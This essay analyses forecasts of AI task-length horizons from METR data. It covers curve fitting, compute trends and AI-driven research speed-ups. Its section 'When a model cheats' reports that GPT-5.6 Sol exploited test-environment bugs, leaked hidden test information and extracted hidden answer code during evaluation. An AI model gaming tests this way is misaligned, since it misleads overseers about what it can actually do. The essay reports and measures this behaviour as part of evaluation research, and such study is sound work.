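The METR author accepts much of this and explains why it is hard to fix. AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, by rewarding success, so models get a lot of practice at such tasks. To build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would need more realistic training environments than the companies have. METR also mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection.

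The author still stands by the growth rate, which errors at single points hardly change. This is a good defence against noisy timings, but it answers doubts about realism only if the gap between the benchmark and real work stays constant. If models are always ten times worse at real work, the real milestone arrives 3.3 doublings late. If the gap widens, real-world progress also has a longer doubling time, and the delay grows with every doubling.

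### When a model cheats

Automatic scoring is also vulnerable to cheating, which became a serious problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

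METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the figure to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

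The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about 600 days at the January pace. The January forecast for late June 2026 is a horizon of about 16.5 hours. The model's horizon was somewhat below that under METR's usual rule, but if cheating is counted as success, the model had passed the one-month milestone 14 months early.

METR's usual rule suits the milestone best, since an employer who needs a working program can't use one that passes the tests without working. The rule may understate what a model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. METR adds that its prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. A forecaster using the January milestone should therefore set the rule on cheating in advance, along with the task length and the success rate.

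METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to assess a model's risks when the main measurement fails. But the conclusion can't also be evidence that the trend continued, because METR used the trend to reach it.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new results on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, which their title describes as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The suite now includes more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. According to the same report, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working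 week.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) rather than 131 days, the January forecast would give late May 2027 instead of early September. But that calculation would combine a starting horizon from one set of tasks with a growth rate from another. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures lay within the old intervals. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 289 to 320 minutes. Horizons measured on a suite with more open-ended tasks may not match the old figures so well.

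METR also tested tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article links the contrast to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This method works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and may take a long time to show. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

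Results like these are hard to place on the time horizon scale. If every model fails every task of a certain kind, whatever its length, the success curve never crosses 50% and there is no horizon to extrapolate. The formula in the January forecast can estimate when models will reach a milestone for coding tasks with automatic checks. But if the milestone also includes designing a useful evaluation, the formula can't produce a date, because METR's result provides no starting horizon for that part.

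### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on their own work, which shows the gap more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research tasks that its staff delegated to AI agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

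Success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, from August to October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. It also says that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

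Naam compares such data with what benchmarks would suggest. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart for a single period. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's trend would predict.

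The 16 minutes include an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment narrows the gap, which works against Naam's own argument, and he writes that uncertainty about it doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such problems. If a fifth of all assignments were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%.

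OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Suppose the tasks of two to four hours all take 2.8 hours and those of four to eight hours all take 5.7, the geometric means of the two ranges. Drawing METR's success curve through the two points gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

If one in five assignments was impossible, October's success rates on the rest would be 58% and 44%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes. The 50% horizon would only about double, to just over four hours. Naam's conclusion about the size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how many assignments were impossible.

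The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. A working week is about 40 hours, which is 18 times the 50% horizon of two hours and 13 minutes. If one assignment in five is impossible, the ratio falls to about ten. Both ratios are only approximate because they compare the public models METR tested with whatever agents OpenAI's researchers were using.

The growth rates in the table also differ. The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The slow growth at 80% could come from the shape of the curve, since both 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16. Worse performance on long tasks would have produced a longer 80% horizon, the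 same flaw the METR author described.

Some of the gap may also come from differences in whose task times are used. If OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, who know the code and the field, a tenfold difference in speed between experts and METR's testers would reduce Naam's ratios from 33 and 41 to about three and four. Because the factors multiply, this difference could account for most of the gaps, though Naam mentions the tenfold estimate and argues that the gaps are too large for it to explain.

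An agent with a low success rate can still be useful, because a researcher can correct its work or try again. In an OpenAI survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

Based on the internal data, a second milestone for the January forecast could be 50% success on month-long assignments inside an AI company. Starting from two hours and 13 minutes in October 2026, the horizon needs 6.2 doublings to reach 167 hours, or one month of work. It would get there in January 2029 if each doubling takes 131 days, or in about May 2029 if each takes five months, as OpenAI's own figures suggest.

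## Whether growth will stay exponential

Every date so far rests on the assumption that the time horizon keeps doubling at the same pace until it reaches the milestone. Growth might instead slow as it approaches a ceiling, or each doubling might take less time than the last. Existing measurements fit all three patterns, which lead to very different dates.

### Three curves that start alike

In exponential growth, the horizon h rises each day by a fixed fraction r of its current length:

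dh/dt = r × h

The solution is the exponential curve the date formula is based on, and its doubling time is 0.693/r. A doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a growth rate r of about 0.53% a day.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives it from exponential growth by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and later dominates:

dh/dt = r × h × (1 − h/K)

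h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the inflection point, the date when the horizon reaches half its ceiling and gains the most hours per day. This curve has the same S-shape as METR's success curve, but it describes how horizons rise over the years.

Under logistic growth, the growth rate of the time horizon h is r(1 − h/K), where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%. At a fifth, the doubling time has lengthened from 131 to 164 days, just outside METR's interval of 107 to 161 days.

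In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simplest version multiplies the time by a fixed factor d at every step. If the first doubling takes D days, n doublings take

D × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The 4.97 doublings in the January forecast then take about 534 days instead of 650, and the milestone arrives in mid-May 2027. As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds D/(1 − d), which is ten times the initial doubling time. The horizon would therefore become infinite after 1,310 days, in late June 2029.

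Superexponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. Five doublings then take only 2.3 times as long as the first, but the sum of all the doubling times has no limit, so the horizon never becomes infinite. Ord thinks forecasters have neglected growth of this kind. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In his view, something the equations leave out must take over before the date when they give an infinite value.

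All three curves in the table start at the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and initially grow at nearly the same pace. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 334 hours, twice the milestone, and the superexponential curve has a d of 0.9.

| Date | Exponential | Logistic | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 5.3 h | 5.3 h | 5.3 h |
| mid-August 2026 | 21 h | 20 h | 23 h |
| early May 2027 | 85 h | 69 h | 154 h |
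| mid-January 2028 | 341 h | 170 h | 2,200 h |
| early October 2028 | 1,365 h | 269 h | 212,000 h |

The highest curve is only 14% above the lowest after almost nine months. That is too small a difference to detect when METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spans a factor of more than four. The superexponential curve has almost reached the milestone by the time the curves are far enough apart to tell which one is right.

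A ceiling delays the milestone noticeably only if it is close to the milestone. The delay relative to exponential growth is D × log2((K − H₀)/(K − M)), where D is the initial doubling time, K is the ceiling, H₀ is the starting value and M is the milestone. A ceiling of 1,670 hours, ten times the milestone, adds 19 days. A ceiling of 334 hours adds about four months, and one of 200 hours adds 11 months. If the ceiling is 167 hours or less, the milestone is never reached.

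### A logistic curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a levelling off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. On their curve, recent progress lies on the nearly straight middle of the S.

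Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two teams measured a curve's distance from the data. Both used least squares, but Ge and colleagues squared the errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fits its trend to the horizons' logarithms. Suppose a curve lies 20% below the measured horizons of both GPT-4 (four minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes). The errors are 0.8 and 27 minutes, so after squaring, GPT-5's error counts nearly 1,200 times as much as GPT-4's. In logarithms, the two errors are equal because the curve is off by the same ratio in both cases.

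A curve fitted to raw minutes can therefore be badly wrong about early models while barely increasing the sum of squared errors. If it gave GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds, it would be 60 times too high but would add less than four to the sum. The last few models largely determine the result. Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in METR's measurements grows with the horizon, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the interval is more than nine hours wide. Fitting raw minutes would be reasonable if METR measured every horizon to within the same number of minutes.

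Ge and colleagues also explain why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which AI companies improved with more data and larger models. The other is reasoning, or working through a problem step by step before answering, which companies have trained explicitly since OpenAI's o1 models of late 2024. The equation is

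horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. Base and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve, and the reasoning term is zero for AI models without that training. In the fit, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Reasoning took off as base capability levelled off, so total growth stayed fast. The projection stays close to METR's until early July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

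They support this with a proof about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. Its growth rate is the sum of the curves' growth rates, so growth slows from the first inflection point onwards as each curve levels off. METR's horizons, however, have grown faster since reasoning models appeared. The fitted equation can match this speed-up because reasoning's contribution is zero until 2024 and then rises quickly.

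Ge and colleagues compare five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared misses. Its square root is the size of a typical miss, in minutes if they kept METR's unit.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 min |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential curve | 339.93 | 18 min |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 min |
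| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 min |

The single logistic curve has the smallest error, but it is also the only one fitted to minimise this error. METR minimised squared errors on a log scale, and the base-and-reasoning versions maximise the probability of the observed successes and failures on individual tasks. When γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential base-and-reasoning equation in the last row turns into METR's exponential curve, so it could have matched METR's error. Its error is eight times as large because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it, not because of the shape of growth.

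They concede that the comparison isn't fair, that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their equations have more parameters than METR's. They also say that multiplying base and reasoning needs much more validation and that two components leave out other sources of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of it are. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the same aim, and it also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

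The single logistic curve can already be checked, because its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which falls on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 137 minutes. The curve was still rising then, so if it passes close to GPT-5, its value at the inflection point was below 137 minutes and its ceiling is below about four and a half hours. Even if GPT-5 accounted for the curve's entire error, the ceiling would be at most five and a quarter hours.

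Later results make it almost certain that the ceiling was too low. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data set and reached four hours and 49 minutes on the same suite. That result alone is weak evidence, because its 95% interval, quoted in the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, runs from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours with an interval starting at five hours, is stronger evidence, although METR doubts that the figure is robust and measured it on the enlarged suite.

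This counts against only one logistic curve. A curve with a ceiling of several hundred hours would fit the same measurements, and the base-and-reasoning projection didn't diverge from METR's until July 2026. The November report that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but it is second-hand and based on different tasks.

### How little the past data settle

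A fairer comparison fits every curve shape to the same data in the same way. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, does this with a method from educational testing. Each AI model has an ability, like a student, and each task has a difficulty, like an exam question. Difficulty rises with the time people need for the task but also varies randomly, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability rises with the model's release date along one of four curves. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth of the time horizon, a quadratic curve to faster than exponential growth, and a power law to either faster or slower growth, while a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

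Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and all four did about equally well. They give different dates for a one-month horizon, and the dates for a horizon of 125 years are further apart still:

| Curve for ability | One month, average date | One month, 95% interval | 125 years, average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
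| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | | almost never |

The straight line has the same 4.3-month doubling time as the January forecast, but the date it predicts is a year later. If Moss counts a month as about 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours, the horizon needs 2.1 more doublings, which would explain nine months of the difference.

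The data do contain some information about the shape of growth. The power law could have bent towards slower growth, but it accelerated when fitted to the data. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, but the data barely changed the date Moss had assumed beforehand. A METR researcher replied to the post that measurements going back to 2019 were available, and guessed that they would favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss added them, the scores of the four curves moved even closer together.

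Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curve shapes to the data up to a given date, compares their predictions with the next six months of results, and repeats this with later dates. This is a harder test than predicting left-out results from the same period, which mostly tests how well a curve describes the past. Progress has sped up since 2023 on METR's horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three measures, a pair of straight lines (on a logarithmic scale for METR's horizons) described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

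Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale mean that exponential growth changed pace once, and the forecaster can extend the second line. With a smooth superexponential curve, the same speed-up is part of a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI found no speed-up on a fourth measure, based on coding puzzles that allow five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

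The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* directly compares an exponential curve with a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date, and the result is similarly inconclusive. After a penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter, the exponential curve gets a weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. The weights also change a good deal with the choice of early models.

Some of the bends in the trend may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability rises steadily, the horizon grows quickly where difficulty is nearly flat and then slows down. Difficulty could also level off or rise sharply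 among longer tasks, up to the January milestone.

### "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids"

A popular objection to forecasts like the one from January is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (logistic curves). In his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees that they do. Epidemics slow down when few people are left to infect, and the air speed record hasn't risen since ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h. But he replies that a curve doesn't have to bend at the moment someone analyses it.

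Alexander gives examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they continued to fall. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to flatten, and it didn't. Alexander's leading example is the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues. This is a little harsh, since they offered it as a plausible alternative and said they were not making a rigorous forecast. Because he includes only failed predictions, his examples show that people can predict plateaus too early, but not how often a predicted plateau arrives on time.

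The essay's positive proposal is more useful. Forecasters should preferably understand the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it. Those who know nothing about the process should fall back on Lindy's Law, which holds that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so he would expect another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. His figure matches a simple formula for the chance that a trend that is T years old lasts at least x more years:

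P = T / (T + x)

In January 2026, the forecast depended on the trend lasting another 20 months. If the trend is seven years old, the formula gives an 81% chance of that. But the doubling time of 131 days describes only models released since 2023. If the trend is three years old, the chance falls to 64%, and if it began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, to 44%. The chance depends on which earlier change of pace counts as the start of the trend. The choice between Epoch AI's two straight lines and one smooth curve depends on the same question. A trend can also end by speeding up, in which case the milestone arrives early.

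Alexander uses the law mainly to shift the burden of proof. Someone who claims that the horizon will never reach 167 hours should explain what will stop it or why the default doesn't apply. The demand is fair and applies equally to people who are sure that growth will accelerate.

### The case for faster than exponential growth

The best-known forecast with superexponential growth is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 together with a timeline model. The model gave 45% weight to the assumption that each doubling of the horizon is 10% easier than the last. "Easier" here means needing a smaller increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. Measured in factors of ten, the increase needed for each doubling is d times the previous one. If effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, this is the same d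 as in the formula for doubling times.

The project's main argument starts from a point in METR's original paper. A system that could do everything human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50% at every task length, would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially.

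The conclusion follows, but success might not stay above 50% on tasks of every length. The AI Futures Project defends the claim that it would in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The project assumes that an AI system gets as much time as a person would need, and computing power in proportion, which leaves plenty of room to find and fix mistakes on long tasks. For a system far better than people at long projects, the success rate might then rise with task length, or fall but settle above 80%. The project considers a fall below 80%, even at extreme lengths, less likely but possible.

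*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* disagrees. With METR's success curve, a 50% horizon becomes infinite only if success stops falling with task length, and human success falls too. Extending the curve for METR's human testers gives them a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks. An AI system could therefore match people at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. The essay proposes measuring the task length up to which an AI model beats the human testers. That length becomes infinite once the model's success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer. On that measure, the hyperbola gets a weight of 0.99. METR doesn't rely much on the human success rates because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

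An infinite horizon is also hard to reach. Suppose that for each hour's worth of work, an AI model has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the result and that it never notices. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.99^t, which falls to 50% at 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so an error rate that halves every 131 days produces ordinary exponential growth. The horizon would become infinite only if the model stopped making such mistakes completely.

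A horizon that eventually becomes infinite could still grow exponentially for years beforehand. The AI Futures Project concedes this, though it expects the acceleration to show earlier. Its second argument is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so extending the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should take less new ability than extending it from one to two minutes.

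Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, tried to quantify this from his own experience as a programmer, without first working out what his estimates implied for d. Comparing tasks of one to four hours with tasks of one to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. He doesn't consider this strong evidence. But if his intuition is right, most of the acceleration comes after the horizon has passed a few weeks, too late to bring the January milestone forward by much.

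### titotal's critique and the effect of d

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. According to the project's response, titotal mainly objected that the model had neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data, and that people shouldn't base life decisions on it. Another of titotal's points was that many curves fit the same horizons but give very different forecasts. The project agrees with this point, but argues that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, which it considers worse.

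titotal noticed a strange property of the superexponential curve as well. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is D/(1 − d), and the current horizon doesn't appear in that expression. With a d of 0.9, the January example reaches infinity in June 2029 whether Claude Opus 4.5 starts at 320 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds.

The project answers that the doubling time should depend on a model's current horizon. A model with a shorter horizon is earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer. If Claude Opus 4.5 had started at 160 minutes, its first doubling should have taken 131/0.9 days, or about 146, and everything after that would come 146 days later. This makes the curve coherent, but METR estimates the doubling time separately from the level of the horizons. If METR discovered that every horizon it had published was double the true value, the measured doubling time would still be 131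 days, and the date of infinity would still be June 2029. That date depends only on D and d, and no one has measured d.

titotal also ran the timeline model backwards and found that its superexponential version matched past horizons poorly. The project blamed this mostly on a bug in its code, in the part that estimates how much AI speeds up AI research. The corrected version matches the past much better, which the authors call luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing. Fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder, the system the model forecasts, back by nine months. Together with corrections prompted by another critic and some of the project's own, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

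The authors nevertheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They base this on the two conceptual arguments and say the past data provide little evidence either way. For their next model, they chose a median d of 0.92.

The table shows how much the January forecast depends on d. Only d varies, and the first doubling stays at 131 days. A d of 1.1 means each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

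| d | One-month horizon | One-year horizon (2,000 h) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | late January 2028 | around 1 June 2030 | never |
| 1 | early September 2027 | mid-December 2028 | never |
| 0.92 | early June 2027 | early March 2028 | May 2030 |
| 0.9 | mid-May 2027 | mid-January 2028 | late June 2029 |
| 0.85 | late March 2027 | mid-September 2027 | mid-April 2028 |

The dates for the one-month milestone span ten months. METR's interval for the doubling time moves the same forecast by about nine months, so measuring the current pace more precisely would improve the forecast about as much as settling the debate about d. For a one-year horizon, the dates span more than two and a half years.

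## What drives the trend

Horizons grew because AI companies trained their models with more computing power, found better algorithms, spent more money and hired more researchers. Because these inputs rose together year after year, the release date in METR's regression can stand in for all of them. The January forecast therefore depends on these inputs continuing to grow as before.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half as much training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

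### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* what happens to METR's trend if companies can't keep buying computing power at the old pace. They used OpenAI's tax filings and data from Epoch AI to estimate how much the company spent on computing for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025. They then converted the dollars into computing operations, which required some guesswork about chips and prices. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both follow roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

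Two lines that rise together don't show that one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but share algorithms. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. Their regression fits the logarithm of the horizon to the logarithm of training compute, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark but one slope for all 30 data points. The shared slope explains 91% of the variation that the constants leave unexplained, or 95% after correcting for the larger models having had too little training data for their size.

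The slope is about 0.454, which leads to this equation, with all growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale:

growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

With unchanged algorithms, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency).

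The forecast also needs an assumption about where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they come from experiments, and that computing power alone limits how many experiments researchers can run. Algorithmic progress then slows in proportion to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out a surge of progress from AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips. When they add human researchers to the equation, halving the growth of compute still slows the horizon's growth by about 45%.

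If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the equation gives a horizon doubling time of 202 days, close to METR's long-run figure. If the growth of compute then halves, to 2.1-fold a year, the doubling time rises to 404 days if algorithmic progress slows in proportion, or 278 days if it continues at 3.5-fold a year. The regression doesn't show which of these would happen, because it compares models with the same algorithms.

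For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as The Information reported them, and extend the growth rate of the last year. Compute keeps to roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. They compare the resulting dates with METR's seven-month trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% success | about 2 years |
| One month, 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
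| One month, 80% success | about 7 years |
| One week, 50% success, diminishing returns to compute | about 7 years |

The more distant a milestone is, the more of the remaining growth falls in the slow years. In the last row, each further multiplication of compute adds less to the horizon than the one before. The curve flattens slightly among the largest models in the two model families, which gives some support for this, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider data from only two families decisive.

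The same compute path would hardly affect the January forecast, because September 2027 comes before the slowdown. Chip supply in 2029 matters much more to a forecast that assumes a doubling every seven months than to one that assumes a doubling every 131 days. But the faster pace is a problem for the theory that horizons grow in proportion to compute. For the doubling time to fall from 207 to 131 days, compute must have started growing about 1.6 times as fast, or something else must have changed.

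### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI itself may be part of what changed. Researchers now use AI models to write code and run experiments, so better models can speed up the development of later ones. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

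METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. People remain in charge of the research and mostly use the models as assistants.

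Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express, users of its most capable internal model said on average, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic's engineers also wrote eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

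Individual researchers can become much more productive while the company's overall research only doubles in speed. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast while the rest of the work stays the same, the researcher's whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. In a July note for METR (2026), one researcher guessed that overall research speed would double once individual researchers became about 3.5 times as productive.

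Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

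The effect on time horizons is also unclear. If the January forecast's doubling time had fallen by a factor of 1.9, to 69 days, the best models would have reached 167 hours around 2 November 2026. According to the reports on METR's November update, they had reached about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Part of the gap may come from the newer, unreleased models that METR included at Anthropic, which raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says people who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump and then a return to the old pace. The index and the time horizon may also have stopped moving together.

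### Spending and other explanations

The speed-up since October 2025 might have temporary causes. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

More money could be driving the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he could observe. Much of this acceleration reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue grows about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Revenue pays for staff and training data as well as compute, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out spending as a cause.

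Companies may also be relying on a source of rapid progress that they will soon use up. On the Alignment Forum, the commenter matheus popst argues that they are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend in METR's January data, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. If this kind of training takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can increase it tenfold and still use only 10% of its compute. Once it takes half, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. The post predicts that horizon growth will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027, which could be before the January milestone.

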